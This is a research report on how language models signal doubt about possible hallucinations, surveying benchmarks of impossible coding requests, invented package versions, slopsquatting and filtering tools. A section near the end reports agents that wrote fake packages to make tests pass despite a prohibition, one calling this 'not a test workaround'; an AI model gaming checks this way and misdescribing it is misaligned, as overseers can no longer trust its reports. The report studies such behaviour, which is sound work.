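# Caveats, checks and refusals after a language model recognises a possible hallucination

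## How a model shows that it doubts its own output

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting which short fragment of text is likely to come next. Likely text is often true, but not always, and models regularly describe software packages that nobody published or facts that have no source. A hallucination is content like this, which the model presents as fact although it has no basis in the world, in the model's sources or in the task.

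A model sometimes shows signs of treating its own output as possibly invented. These signs may appear in the text ("I am not certain this function exists"), or researchers may find them in the numbers the model computes while it writes. Either counts as recognition, which this report also calls "doubt" without implying anything about feelings. The model may then warn the reader, look up the doubtful item, decline to continue, or continue regardless. If warnings, checks and refusals reliably followed invented content but not sound content, a user or a supervising program could treat them as a safety signal, an observable behaviour that helps decide whether to trust, review or stop the output.

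### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about whether "hallucination" covers any factual error or only an error stated with confidence. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) audits 91 text-based papers with the word in their titles, published at five major machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 40% of the papers, the term meant any factual error, however the model worded it. In 35% it meant a confident or plausible error. In 21% it meant output that departs from a supplied document, which is the older usage, and in 4% it meant output that contradicts itself.

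Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had each been first author on a hallucination paper. All but one said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The sample is small, and the team itself argues for defining hallucination as confident error, though it collected the answers before showing anyone its hypotheses.

The choice of definition can change the count a good deal. Kim and colleagues put factual questions to two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and then repeated the questions the models had got wrong, with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. When every instruction asked for an answer only, 36% of these questions stayed wrong under all variants without any expression of doubt. The researchers then added one instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.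 The 36% fell to 4%, and the share of questions that drew an expression of doubt, but never a right answer, rose from 2% to 32%. On the confident-error definition, that 32% no longer counts as hallucination. (A single doubtful reply among all the variants was enough for this label, so a user who asked the original question may still have received a confident wrong answer.)

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, also reserve "hallucination" for confident errors. They treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis that the reader can weigh. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, instead define hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that the user can observe. They want every evaluation to specify the "world" it measures against, which for a question about software might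 be the list of published releases.

When studying caveats, it is more useful to count inventions and warnings separately. Under the confident-error definition, an invention that carries a warning is not a hallucination, so nobody can measure how often hallucinations carry warnings. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) counts the two separately in a benchmark of programming requests that cannot be met. A reply that calls the task impossible but then supplies the code still counts as a hallucination. The paper also distinguishes hallucinations from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it relies on.

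### A request for a version that was never released

Suppose a user asks for Python code that encrypts a file with version 41.9.0 of *cryptography*, a real library. The number looks right because it follows the library's numbering, but the maintainers never released that version, so it is missing from PyPI, the public registry from which Python developers install libraries. Someone has to replace the version itself, so a debugger can't help.

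Requests like this one are among the 24 kinds in the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues. Models also invent version numbers without prompting from the user. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry analysis of 36,870 software upgrade recommendations made with the help of language models, in which 27.76% of the suggested versions were hallucinations.

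### When doubt can arise

A model can first notice a problem when it reads the request, and whether it does depends a lot on whether the request looks odd. The 17 open-weight models that Dasu and colleagues tested caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but when the request named a correctly spelled but fictional package for npm, the JavaScript registry, they fabricated an answer 94% of the time. Version 41.9.0 contains no misspelling, so it probably belongs with the harder cases. Phrasing matters too. Requests worded as a task for internal documentation drew hallucinations 64% of the time, against 43% for requests worded as coming from a learner, although each request appeared in only one wording, so the comparison is observational.

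Doubt can also arise while the model is reasoning or writing. Many recent models reason at length before giving a final answer, and the user may never see that reasoning. One such model, MiniMax-M3, used up its limit of 16,384 tokens (text fragments) without giving an answer on 28 of 361 prompts. A related model, MiniMax-M2.7, did the same on 10. Four fifths of these unfinished replies concerned tasks that are impossible in theory. When Dasu and colleagues reran the ten MiniMax-M2.7 prompts, six of the nine replies they had scored as non-answers became refusals. So a model may be about to refuse when it runs out of tokens, but the user receives nothing, which looks like a technical fault.

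If the model can run commands, a tool result gives it another chance to notice a mistake. Trying to install *cryptography* 41.9.0, for example, produces an error, which is evidence against the code the model has just written. The model must weigh that evidence against what its training suggests, and it could wrongly dismiss a correct error message or trust a bad search result. Yona and colleagues argue that current evaluations don't measure this step because they score the final answer, so a low rate of hallucination may come from good search results rather than from the model recognising that it needed to search.

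Finally, a user may challenge the output by asking, "Are you sure 41.9.0 exists?" Research cited by Dasu and colleagues found that models defer to the stance a user implies, so a model might apologise for the version number whether or not the release is real. An admission after such a challenge is therefore weaker evidence that the model recognised a possible hallucination than an unprompted warning is.

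### Doubt in the text and doubt inside the model

Anyone can read stated doubt off the page. Internal doubt takes measurement. The experiments in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, measured both. For stated confidence, the researchers asked the model for a whole number from 0 to 100. For internal confidence, they averaged the probability that the model had assigned to each token of its answer:

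$$\text{internal confidence} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ to the second, and so on. Each probability depends on the image, the question and the preceding tokens. A result near 1 means that the model gave nearly all the probability to the tokens it wrote. Other researchers sample several answers to the same question and look for conflicts, or train a detector on the model's internal activations.

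A model can have internal doubt without stating it, because putting doubt into words is a separate skill. In a pilot for the image experiments, SmolVLM produced a readable confidence number on only one of five items, even with the best of three prompts. The probabilities needed for the formula, by contrast, come with every answer a model generates. Five items are too few to prove much, but *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a similar gap. It reports an uncertainty signal, measured throughout the training of a 318-million-parameter language model for classical Chinese, that never appeared in the model's text on its own. The skill seems learnable, since the same paper cites earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to state well-calibrated confidence in words. Yona and colleagues blame the training material, in which writers mostly sound authoritative,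 and add that the later stages of training tend to make models even more overconfident.

A model can also learn only the wording of doubt. Developers can train a model on examples of hedging, but the examples stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training. The model can then learn to answer "I don't know" about a fact it does know. It might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a rare name appears. A caveat alone does not show that a model's stated doubt matches its measurable doubt, a match researchers call faithful uncertainty.

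A model can also give a wrong answer without showing either kind of doubt. In the request for 41.9.0, the user has supplied the number, so the model only needs to copy it. Copied text is easy to predict, so the average probability could be high even though the release does not exist. If the model had chosen the number itself, a spread of probability over different digits would be more informative.

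Some errors that don't show in a model's wording can still be detected from its internal states. Kim and colleagues compared seven uncertainty-based detectors on errors that persisted under every rewording without any stated doubt. Detectors that used the model's internal states were best at finding these errors, and those that used its words were worst. On average, the seven detectors missed 50.4% of the persistent errors that remained once "I don't know" was an allowed answer, with large differences between methods.

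### Caveat, check, refusal or carrying on

A caveat tells the reader that a statement may be wrong or that a named thing may not exist. For the encryption request, the model might write, "I have no record of a 41.9.0 release, so confirm it on PyPI before installing." If it then supplies code that still requires 41.9.0, that is hedged compliance. The warning helps, but the code still contains the invented version number, and the user has to check it.

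A check compares the doubtful item with outside evidence. For example, the model queries PyPI, finds that version 41.9.0 is not in the list of releases, tells the user, and offers code for a version that exists. It does not count as a check if the model only rereads its own answer, or writes "I have verified this version" without looking anything up.

In the context of hallucination, a refusal means declining a request because nobody could meet it truthfully, as in "I can't write code for 41.9.0, because there is no such release." Models also refuse on grounds of policy, and the two kinds of refusal can look alike. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined how models respond to harmful requests. Of the reasons they gave for not complying, 70% were ethical, but 23% of the refusals gave no reason. Searching for "I can't help with that" would not show whether the model had recognised a non-existent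 version or applied a rule about encryption.

A model that carries on gives an install command for *cryptography* 41.9.0 and code that looks as if it works, perhaps with a comment on what is new in that version. Without a caveat, this is confident fabrication. For example, Dasu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model they tested, about a nonexistent npm package called dotenv-vault-lite. It replied with installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. A model can also carry on less obviously, by writing code for some other release without mentioning the switch.

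A model can make two kinds of mistake here. A miss is a hallucination with no caveat, check or refusal. A false alarm is a caveat, admission or refusal when the output was sound or the request could be met. Testing for false alarms requires a comparison case, such as version 41.0.3 of the same library, which is on PyPI and installs without error.

| What the model does | User asks for 41.9.0 (never released) | User asks for 41.0.3 (released) |
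|---|---|---|
| Adds a caveat that the version may not exist | Warranted warning, though any code requiring 41.9.0 is still a hallucination | False alarm |
| Checks PyPI | Finds no such release and can tell the user | Confirms the release, at the cost of a lookup |
| Refuses because the version does not exist | Correct refusal | False alarm |
| Writes the code without comment | Miss | Correct answer |

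A check that confirms version 41.0.3 shows only that the release exists. Wang and colleagues point out that it has seven publicly known security vulnerabilities.

To look for false alarms, Dasu and colleagues edited some of their impossible requests just enough to make them solvable, producing 91 control tasks. Only one of 1,547 responses to the controls was a wrongful refusal. This figure leaves out needless caveats, and a model can get a perfect score by rarely refusing anything. CodeLlama 7B, for example, wrongly refused none of the controls but also refused just 3% of the impossible requests.

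### Specific caveats and standard disclaimers

Some products put a line such as "AI-generated code may contain errors; check all versions before use" under every answer. The advice happens to be good for the 41.9.0 request, and a crude count would include the line as a caveat. But the line gives no information about that version, because it would also appear under code for 41.0.3.

Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its stated confidence is accurate on average but does not help the user find the wrong answers. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is known as discrimination.

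One way to tell a specific caveat from a disclaimer is to replace the invented version number, 41.9.0, with a real one and leave the rest of the request unchanged. A caveat prompted by the invented version should then disappear, unlike a disclaimer. The real version should be about as obscure as the invented one, because otherwise a model that hedges at every unfamiliar number would pass the test without having recognised anything about 41.9.0.

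## Warning the user and writing the code anyway

Dasu and colleagues created the 91 solvable controls in their benchmark with swaps of this kind. They gave these controls and 270 impossible programming requests to 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and collected 6,137 responses. The models had between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters.

On the impossible requests, 54% of the responses contained ungrounded code, meaning code that relies on something that doesn't exist or can't be true. Another 31% were refusals, and the remaining 15% were sound answers without a refusal, such as code that used the correct spelling of a misspelled package. On the controls, 95% of the responses were correct and almost none were refusals. The other 5% were hallucinations, even though a real solution was available. Models that hallucinated more on the controls also tended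 to hallucinate more on the impossible requests (a correlation of 0.64), which suggests that the benchmark measures more than how easily trick questions fool a model.

MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, hallucinated on 23% of the impossible requests and refused 60% of them, while CodeLlama 7B hallucinated on 90%.

### Building and judging the requests

Some of the requests are impossible in theory, such as one for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream, however many there are, using a fixed amount of memory. Others name something that sounds real but isn't, such as an unpublished package or a fictional compiler flag. A smaller group contains misspelled package names, JavaScript libraries requested in Python, and textbook problems with a twist that makes the textbook answer wrong. A model can handle many of these without refusing, which probably accounts for most of the 15%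 above.

Each request has a one-sentence memo stating why nobody can meet it as written. The researchers put each request into one of ten phrasings, from a quick question to an assignment for internal documentation.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses. It saw the request, the response and the memo, and the memo may have biased it towards the expected verdict. For example, when a model ran out of tokens and returned nothing, the judge often called the empty reply a refusal. The researchers overrode these verdicts with a fixed rule, which affected 33 responses.

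One of the researchers also labelled 138 responses by hand. The judge agreed with 94% of these labels on whether a response was a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. That figure may be slightly too high, because the team re-examined every disagreement after seeing the judge's verdict. The judge and the researcher agreed on how a model had hallucinated in only 67% of 42 responses.

Each model answered each prompt once, so the results can't show whether a model that warned the user would do so again if given the same prompt.

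### Four ways of carrying on

In one request, a user on a deadline wants to load environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) with dotenv-vault-lite, a package that doesn't exist. This request fooled 16 of the 17 models.

After its install command, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a line of code that loads the package, listed options for the file's location, its encoding and a debug mode, and added a TypeScript version. The three options also exist in dotenv, a real and popular package, so a developer who knows dotenv would find little to question except the name. If an attacker had registered that name on npm, the install command would download the attacker's code.

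Dasu and colleagues divided hallucinations into four behaviours. The table shows an example of each for this request. Only the confident fabrication is a real response, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Behaviour | What the user would receive | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrication | Instructions for dotenv-vault-lite, with no caveat | 66% |
| Hedged compliance | A remark that the package may not exist, then the same instructions | 19% |
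| Task substitution | Code that loads the settings some other way, with no mention of the change | 13% |
| Degenerate output | A skeleton, repeated text or no answer | 1.5% |

Models warned the user but still wrote the code in about 10% of all responses to impossible requests (19% of the 54%), and refused in 31%. So about a quarter of the responses with either a refusal or a warning still supplied the code.

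Confident fabrications often contained details that would discourage a user from checking. Asked about the nonexistent package @secure-io/sanitize, MiniMax-M3 attributed it to Microsoft. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supported a false claim about Intel processors with a made-up quotation from Intel's manual.

The hedged replies also contained a different mix of errors. Among confident fabrications, 60% would fail because the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, and 31% would run, with the false claim only in a comment, a name or the explanation. Among hedged replies, 32% would fail for that reason and 59% would run with that kind of false claim. Users can notice a failed installation without a warning from the model, but they get no such sign from code that runs, and looking up its packages in a registry wouldn't reveal the problem either.

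### What makes a model doubt a request

Models mostly refused requests that looked odd, regardless of how impossible they were. The contrast between fictional npm packages and misspelled names also appears in other requests. Models hallucinated on 87% of requests for nonexistent Rust packages, 42% of requests that broke a well-known limit on computing speed or machine learning or relied on a security myth, and 5% of altered textbook problems.

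Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities. Their hallucination rate on these was 32% for models with at least 80 billion parameters, compared with 84% for those with 7 billion or fewer. For plausible things that don't exist, the rate was 61% in the larger models and 88% in the smaller ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the largest model and still hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent npm and Rust packages. (The researchers ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form and the larger ones at full precision, so size isn't the only difference.)

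Differences between requests explained more of the variance in outcomes (34%) than differences between models did (15%). Ten of the twelve requests for nonexistent npm packages, including the one for dotenv-vault-lite, fooled at least 16 of the 17 models.

The phrasing of a request also affected how often models hallucinated. They did so 63% of the time when asked to modernise a service, and slightly more often when the request was for internal documentation. For quick questions the rate was 44%, and it was about the same for requests from a learner. The rate for documentation was 21 points higher than for these two question-like phrasings (95% interval 8 to 34). Requests that mentioned a deadline (52%) or an instruction from a technical lead (56%) fell in between, so pressure on the user doesn't seem to be the main factor. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models fabricate more when the work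 sounds as if somebody has already approved it. They tested each phrasing with only 21 to 32 requests, though the order stayed the same after they adjusted for the type of request.

A more controlled experiment in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives some support to this idea. It changed only a premise in the question of each arithmetic word problem. One question asked for a total in dollars, but the problem gave no price. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model answered that the total could not be determined because the problem contained no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered 42. The original problem supported neither premise, but the second supplied a number to calculate with.

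Four small and mid-sized open models flagged a problem 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premises were usable. In a separate test, stating a missing fact instead of asking about it reduced flagging by up to 42 points.

A package name may work like the price. When a user asks for dotenv-vault-lite, the model doesn't have to choose a package and can go straight to writing the code. The comparison is limited because, as Madiraju acknowledges, it is reasonable to accept the user's price in a word problem, whereas naming a package doesn't make it exist.

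### Whether models learn to notice before they learn to act

Dasu and colleagues interpret hedged compliance as a stage of learning. In their view, a model first learns to notice that a request is suspect and adds a warning to the code, then later learns to act on what it noticed by refusing. If they are right, hedged compliance should become more common as models improve, then less common as refusals replace it.

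Their main evidence is that CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B hedged 4% of their hallucinations, compared with 29% for the three models that hallucinated least. However, these are shares of hallucinations, and those three models produced far fewer of them. The table below converts the published figures into approximate shares of all impossible requests. The hallucination column includes the hedged replies.

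| Models | Hallucinated | Warned, then wrote the code | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B | 87% | 3% | 4% |
| The twelve models in between | 55% | 12% | 29% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B and MiniMax-M3 | 26% | 8% | 58% |

Hedged replies become more common and then less common as refusals take over, as the two-stage account predicts, but the evidence is thin. The comparison selects the models at the two extremes. Across all 17 models, those that hallucinated less tended to hedge more, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.46) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers call CodeLlama and CodeGemma the two oldest models, yet their own list dates DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B to 2023 and CodeGemma to 2024. CodeLlama and CodeGemma differ from the rest in having hallucinated most. The figures for hedged replies also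 depend on the behaviour labels, on which the judge and the human agreed only two thirds of the time.

A more basic problem is that these are different models from different companies, and nobody tracked any one of them during training. To test this properly, researchers would give the same requests to successive versions of one model during training and check whether warnings appear before refusals.

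Other experiments do show that a model can notice a problem without acting on it. *CausalT5k* (2026) tested five models on reasoning about cause and effect. They named the flaw in an argument in 77% to 91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they named the flaw and then gave a final answer that ignored it. Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw most often, at 91.2%, but only 41.7% of its responses both named the flaw and reached a suitable conclusion. Something similar happened with Madiraju's arithmetic problems. In one condition the largest model, Gemma-4-26B, flagged 79% of the questions as unanswerable and gave an answer to 49%, so at least 27% of its responses must have done both. These labels came from pattern matching, and only 40 responses were checked by hand. None of these experiments shows that models learn to notice problems before they learn to act on them.

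A model's behaviour can also change without further learning. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student project at Uppsala University, Matter (2026) asked AI agents to set up software so that its tests would pass. The software needed a package that the agents had no legitimate way to obtain, so an agent could pass the tests only by writing a fake package or changing the tests.

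Agents running Qwen3.5-Plus passed the tests in 15 of 24 runs even when the prompt explicitly prohibited writing replacements. In one log, the agent mentions the rule, looks for a real copy of the package, mentions the rule again and then writes a fake one. It describes this as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

Matter then built a simpler agent and tried several remedies, with 16 runs for each:

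- With no remedy, Qwen3.5-Plus faked the package in all 16 runs.
- With only a tool for reporting problems, it again did so in all 16 and never used the tool.
- With instructions that banned replacements and told it to stop and explain, it did so in 3. The other 13 runs went on until they hit a limit of 60 steps.
- With those instructions and the reporting tool, and with the run ending once the agent filed a report, it never faked the package. Fifteen runs ended with a report of failure.

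Whether the same model acted on the problem depended partly on whether the instructions named the forbidden behaviour and whether it had a clear way to stop. The samples are small, and faking a package that one cannot download differs from believing in a package that never existed. Still, none of Dasu and colleagues' ten phrasings invites the model to say that a request is impossible, so some of the models that gave hedged replies might have refused if given that option.

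Dasu and colleagues suggest that coding tools could ask the model whether a request is feasible before asking it for the code. Madiraju tried something similar with Gemma-4-E2B, a small model, which had to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its correct rejections of contradictory problems fell from 30% to 5%, and its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 61% to 39%. This was only one prompt on one small model, so a larger model might well do better.

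### Refusals that run out of tokens

The two MiniMax models sometimes used up their whole token limit on reasoning, so the user received no answer and no warning. Dasu and colleagues describe this reasoning as coherent rather than repetitive. It ran to as many as 78,000 characters, and in some cases it broke off just after the model wrote that it would give its final response.

A rerun of MiniMax-M3's 28 unanswered prompts used a limit of 131,072 tokens, eight times the original. Twenty-three finished, the longest after 45,977 tokens, and five used the entire allowance without producing an answer. The main results count unanswered prompts as degenerate hallucinations because the user gets an empty reply. MiniMax-M3's hallucination rate is the lowest in the benchmark even though this adds about five points to it.

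The researchers recommend treating an exhausted token limit as a sign that the task may be impossible, but their control tasks give little support for this. MiniMax-M3 ran out of tokens on 20 of the 270 impossible requests (7%) and 8 of the 91 solvable ones (9%). It did so more often on theoretical impossibilities (17 of 118, or 14%), but a supervising program would not know which requests those were. An empty reply from this model is a reason to try again with a higher limit, and is little evidence of whether the request can be met.

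Long reasoning may still have helped MiniMax-M3. It hallucinated on 31% of the requests involving plausible but nonexistent things, by far the lowest rate of any model and about half the average for large models. But a model that reasons can still hallucinate often. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, which reasons before it answers, hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which is the same size but doesn't reason first.

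### Comparable results for closed models

Dasu and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, such as the leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and they caution that their findings may not apply to those models. The closest results from 2026 come from different tasks.

The closest match to this behaviour is in BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena, which publishes results for it, sorts the answers into clear pushback, acceptance and partial recognition, in which the model flags a problem but still engages with the premise. Partial recognition resembles hedged compliance. Across 88 model configurations, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48%. Among open models, Qwen 3.5 reached 78% and DeepSeek V3.2 only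 13%. Whether a model is closed is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a false premise.

These scores have some limitations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three judges, and the judges agreed about 80% of the time. All the questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. As with the open models, more reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made detection worse.

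GPT-5.5 chat, a closed model, flagged a problem and carried on more often than it clearly pushed back. The May 2026 changelog for petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* lists 39 partial challenges and 34 clear pushbacks for the model on the benchmark's 100 questions.

Closed models also invent package names when the user hasn't suggested one. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave ordinary programming questions to four closed models and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 responses. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. These rates are much lower than those in the impossible-request benchmark, but the two tests measure different things. In Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.8% of the packages it mentioned, yet it accepted every nonexistent npm and Rust package that Dasu and colleagues named. (DeepSeek may have changed the model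 behind its service around the time of the test.) So a model that rarely makes up package names may still accept one from the user. Similarly, *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for a nonexistent package nearly doubled the hallucination rate, though the study included relatively few such requests.

Churilov did not count caveats. The refusal rates, from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.5% for GPT-5.4-mini, include empty replies and other replies without usable code, so they don't show how often a closed model recognised that a package might be hallucinated.

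Matter's experiments included one recent closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Without a remedy, it faked the missing package in all 16 runs, as Qwen3.5-Plus did. When the instructions banned replacements and said to stop and explain, it stopped and reported the failure in all 16 runs, without needing the reporting tool.

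## Checking versions, packages and planned actions

In a May 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues measured how often models invent version numbers for real packages. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow. The questions covered 267 libraries, and the researchers sampled them so that a few popular libraries wouldn't dominate. Each model answered every question under two prompts. One asked for a version number in a comment beside each import, and the other asked for a separate requirements file, which lists the packages to install. The researchers then looked up the versions on PyPI.

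Whether models gave a version at all depended heavily on the format. GPT-5.4 gave one for 95% of the libraries it used when it wrote versions in comments, but for only 6% in a requirements file. Leaving the number out avoids inventing one, but it is little evidence of doubt, since the same model readily gave numbers in comments.

Depending on the model, 79% to 91% of the versions in the comments existed. Of the 2,998 entries that failed the lookup, about 92% followed the library's numbering but matched no release. For the other 8%, PyPI had no package of that name. For example, a model wrote azure_storage instead of azure-storage-blob. Wang and colleagues also counted withdrawn releases as invalid, so a few of the 92% may once have been available.

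The true share of valid versions may be lower than reported. Wang and colleagues give two definitions of this share: one covers only the versions that models wrote, and the other covers all library mentions, with the latest release filled in wherever a model gave no version. Filled-in versions always exist, so counting them would raise the share.

Models also favour old releases. For each model, the researchers compared the median release date of the versions it chose with its training cutoff, the date its training text ends. The gap ranged from 9 months for Kimi-K2.5 to 31 months for Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers had to ask these two models for their cutoffs because the developers don't publish them, so both figures are uncertain. Wang and colleagues think models favour older releases because documentation and dependency files mention them far more often.

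Some versions were newer than the models' cutoffs. Six models with listed cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025 wrote numpy 2.2.5, which came out in April 2025. The researchers conclude that the models extrapolated the next number from the pattern, though some of the listed cutoffs could also be wrong. If the models did extrapolate, a model can guess a version that turns out to exist.

### A version number with a part missing

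OpenCV is an image-processing library that Python developers install as opencv-python. Its version numbers have four parts, such as 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76. Models often wrote 4.8.0 instead. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B each did so 16 times, and Qwen3.5-397B did so 14 times.

The shorter number looks complete because many libraries use three parts, as in numpy 1.24.3. But the line "opencv-python==4.8.0" in a requirements file specifies exactly that release, so the installation fails. Models from different companies made the same mistake, which suggests that it comes from text they all trained on. A developer who asked another model to check the number could easily get the same wrong answer.

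### Asking the model and looking it up

If a user asks whether opencv-python 4.8.0 exists, the model answers from the same training that produced the version number. The number fits the usual pattern, so the model may well say yes. A PyPI lookup adds new information. The release list includes 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76 but no 4.8.0, which exposes the error and suggests a correction.

Experiments on older models suggest that self-checking helps very little with package names. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when CodeLlama had to verify and rewrite its own recommendations, its share of hallucinated packages fell only from 26.3% to 25.5%. Retrieving valid package names and adding them to the prompt brought a larger improvement for another model, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, from 16.1% to 12.2%, but the model could still fail to use those names.

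Wang and colleagues tested two ways to keep newer models from choosing software versions with known security vulnerabilities, which a model also can't identify by rereading its answer. Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions lowered the share of vulnerable versions by at most about two percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 39% to 47%. Giving the models a list of safer versions lowered the share from 33–46% to 10–22%.

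The instruction's one useful side effect was to raise Claude's pass rate from 7% to 24% on a separate set of tasks with ready-made tests, perhaps because it led Claude to choose versions that were easier to install. With the supplied versions, the pass rate reached 46%.

### What each step of a check misses

Suppose an agent has written "opencv-python==4.8.0" in a requirements file, along with some code that uses the library. It can start by using the package manager to check which version the user has installed. It has to look up opencv-python rather than cv2, the name Python code uses to import the library. If the installed version is 4.8.0.76, the agent can write for that version and correct the requirements file.

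However, this describes only one computer. Wang and colleagues found that the package versions DeepSeek-V3.2 chose were compatible with its code on 91% of tasks under Python 3.10 but only 34% under Python 3.12. Many older packages need a module that Python 3.12 no longer includes.

The registry entry shows whether a release exists, if the lookup is sound. Churilov first counted invented package names by checking them against package lists from 2025. For a recount in November 2026, Churilov queried PyPI and npm directly, using two methods for each registry. A name counted as absent only if both methods returned "not found" in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and a time-out or server error counted as unknown. In the recount, every model's hallucination rate was about a fifth lower. The largest cause was that the earlier count had treated correct import names as missing packages.

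A release can exist and still be unsafe. In 37% to 56% of Wang and colleagues' tasks, at least one library version had a publicly known vulnerability. (They included only libraries with a record of vulnerabilities, and they counted the versions they had filled in, so this is not an estimate for Python code in general.)

Releases that all exist can also conflict with one another, and such conflicts were the most common reason installations failed. The researchers retested some of these failures with the same code but replaced the failing version with a neighbouring release. This fixed 17% to 55% of the retested installations, depending on the model.

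Once the agent has a release that installs, it can read that release's documentation to check whether the functions in its code exist and take the arguments it gives them. Documentation for a newer release could mislead it. Wang and colleagues automated a similar check with a type checker, which compares code with the interfaces of the installed package. Of GPT-5.4's solutions to 724 tasks, 77% passed the type checker, but nearly half of those failed their tests. More than a third of the solutions the type checker rejected passed their tests.

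A test run can catch code that installs and calls real functions but gives the wrong result. However, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that a hallucination can get through when the test shares the invented assumption. If an agent invents a function and then tests its code with a stand-in for that function, the test passes. Matter's agents did something similar when they wrote fake packages. Krentsel and colleagues add that extra reviewing agents can't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete description of the task.

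To run a test, the agent must install the package, and a malicious package can then run its own code. The registry check therefore has to come before the test, but it may still let a malicious package through.

### Invented names that somebody registers

Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" for publishing malware under package names that models invent, according to a note in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Once an attacker has registered such a name, a lookup finds a real package and no longer reveals that the model invented the name.

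Few invented package names seem to have been registered so far. Churilov tracked 2,282 names invented by five models, and 25 of them appeared on PyPI or npm within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, but a registration isn't necessarily an attack, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

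All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. An earlier version of Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. People registered none of 87 names on the list and 2 of 101 similar names that weren't on it. With so few names, the comparison could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise in the share of names registered from 1% to about 10%.

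### Filters and constraints around the model

A program outside the model can check package names whether or not the model recognises them as possible hallucinations. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a filter for small models that developers can run on their own computers. It extracts package names from the code and looks them up on PyPI. If a name is listed there, a classifier estimates whether the package is genuine, mostly from its number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. When the filter flags a name, the small model tries again, and after a second failure a larger model takes over.

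The researchers wrote 300 requests, about a third of them designed to provoke invented names. Llama 3.1 8B's answers passed the filter on the first attempt for 186 requests and on a retry for another 28. The remaining 86 went to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which passed on 14 and failed on 72, or about 84%. Raj and Sahu suggest pairing models from different families to avoid such shared errors, but this experiment used only the two Llama models.

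Half of the 179 names that the filter flagged already existed on PyPI, so Raj and Sahu conclude that a simple lookup would catch only half of the hallucinations. That conclusion is doubtful, because many of the flagged lines may have been correct. The filter reads names from import statements, and the existing names included some that Python code uses to import well-known libraries. The most common was pil, the import name for Pillow, with 36 of the 90 flags. Others included faiss, tabula and skimage. The filter has a table for translating import names, but uses it only when PyPI has no package under the original name.

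An early version of the filter picked up words such as "github" and "python" from ordinary sentences, and the model used up its attempts on 79% of requests. After the filter was repaired, that happened on about 29% of a larger set of requests. A program that checks everything can stop a lot of sound work if it misreads what it's checking.

Liu and colleagues' PackMonitor intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing. It detects when the model starts an installation command, then blocks every token that can't lead to a name on an approved list. For instance, a model asked to install Google's Protocol Buffers might write google-protobuf, which isn't a valid package name. PackMonitor makes it finish with a name on the list. Across five models, PackMonitor reduced hallucinated package names in installation commands to zero and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response.

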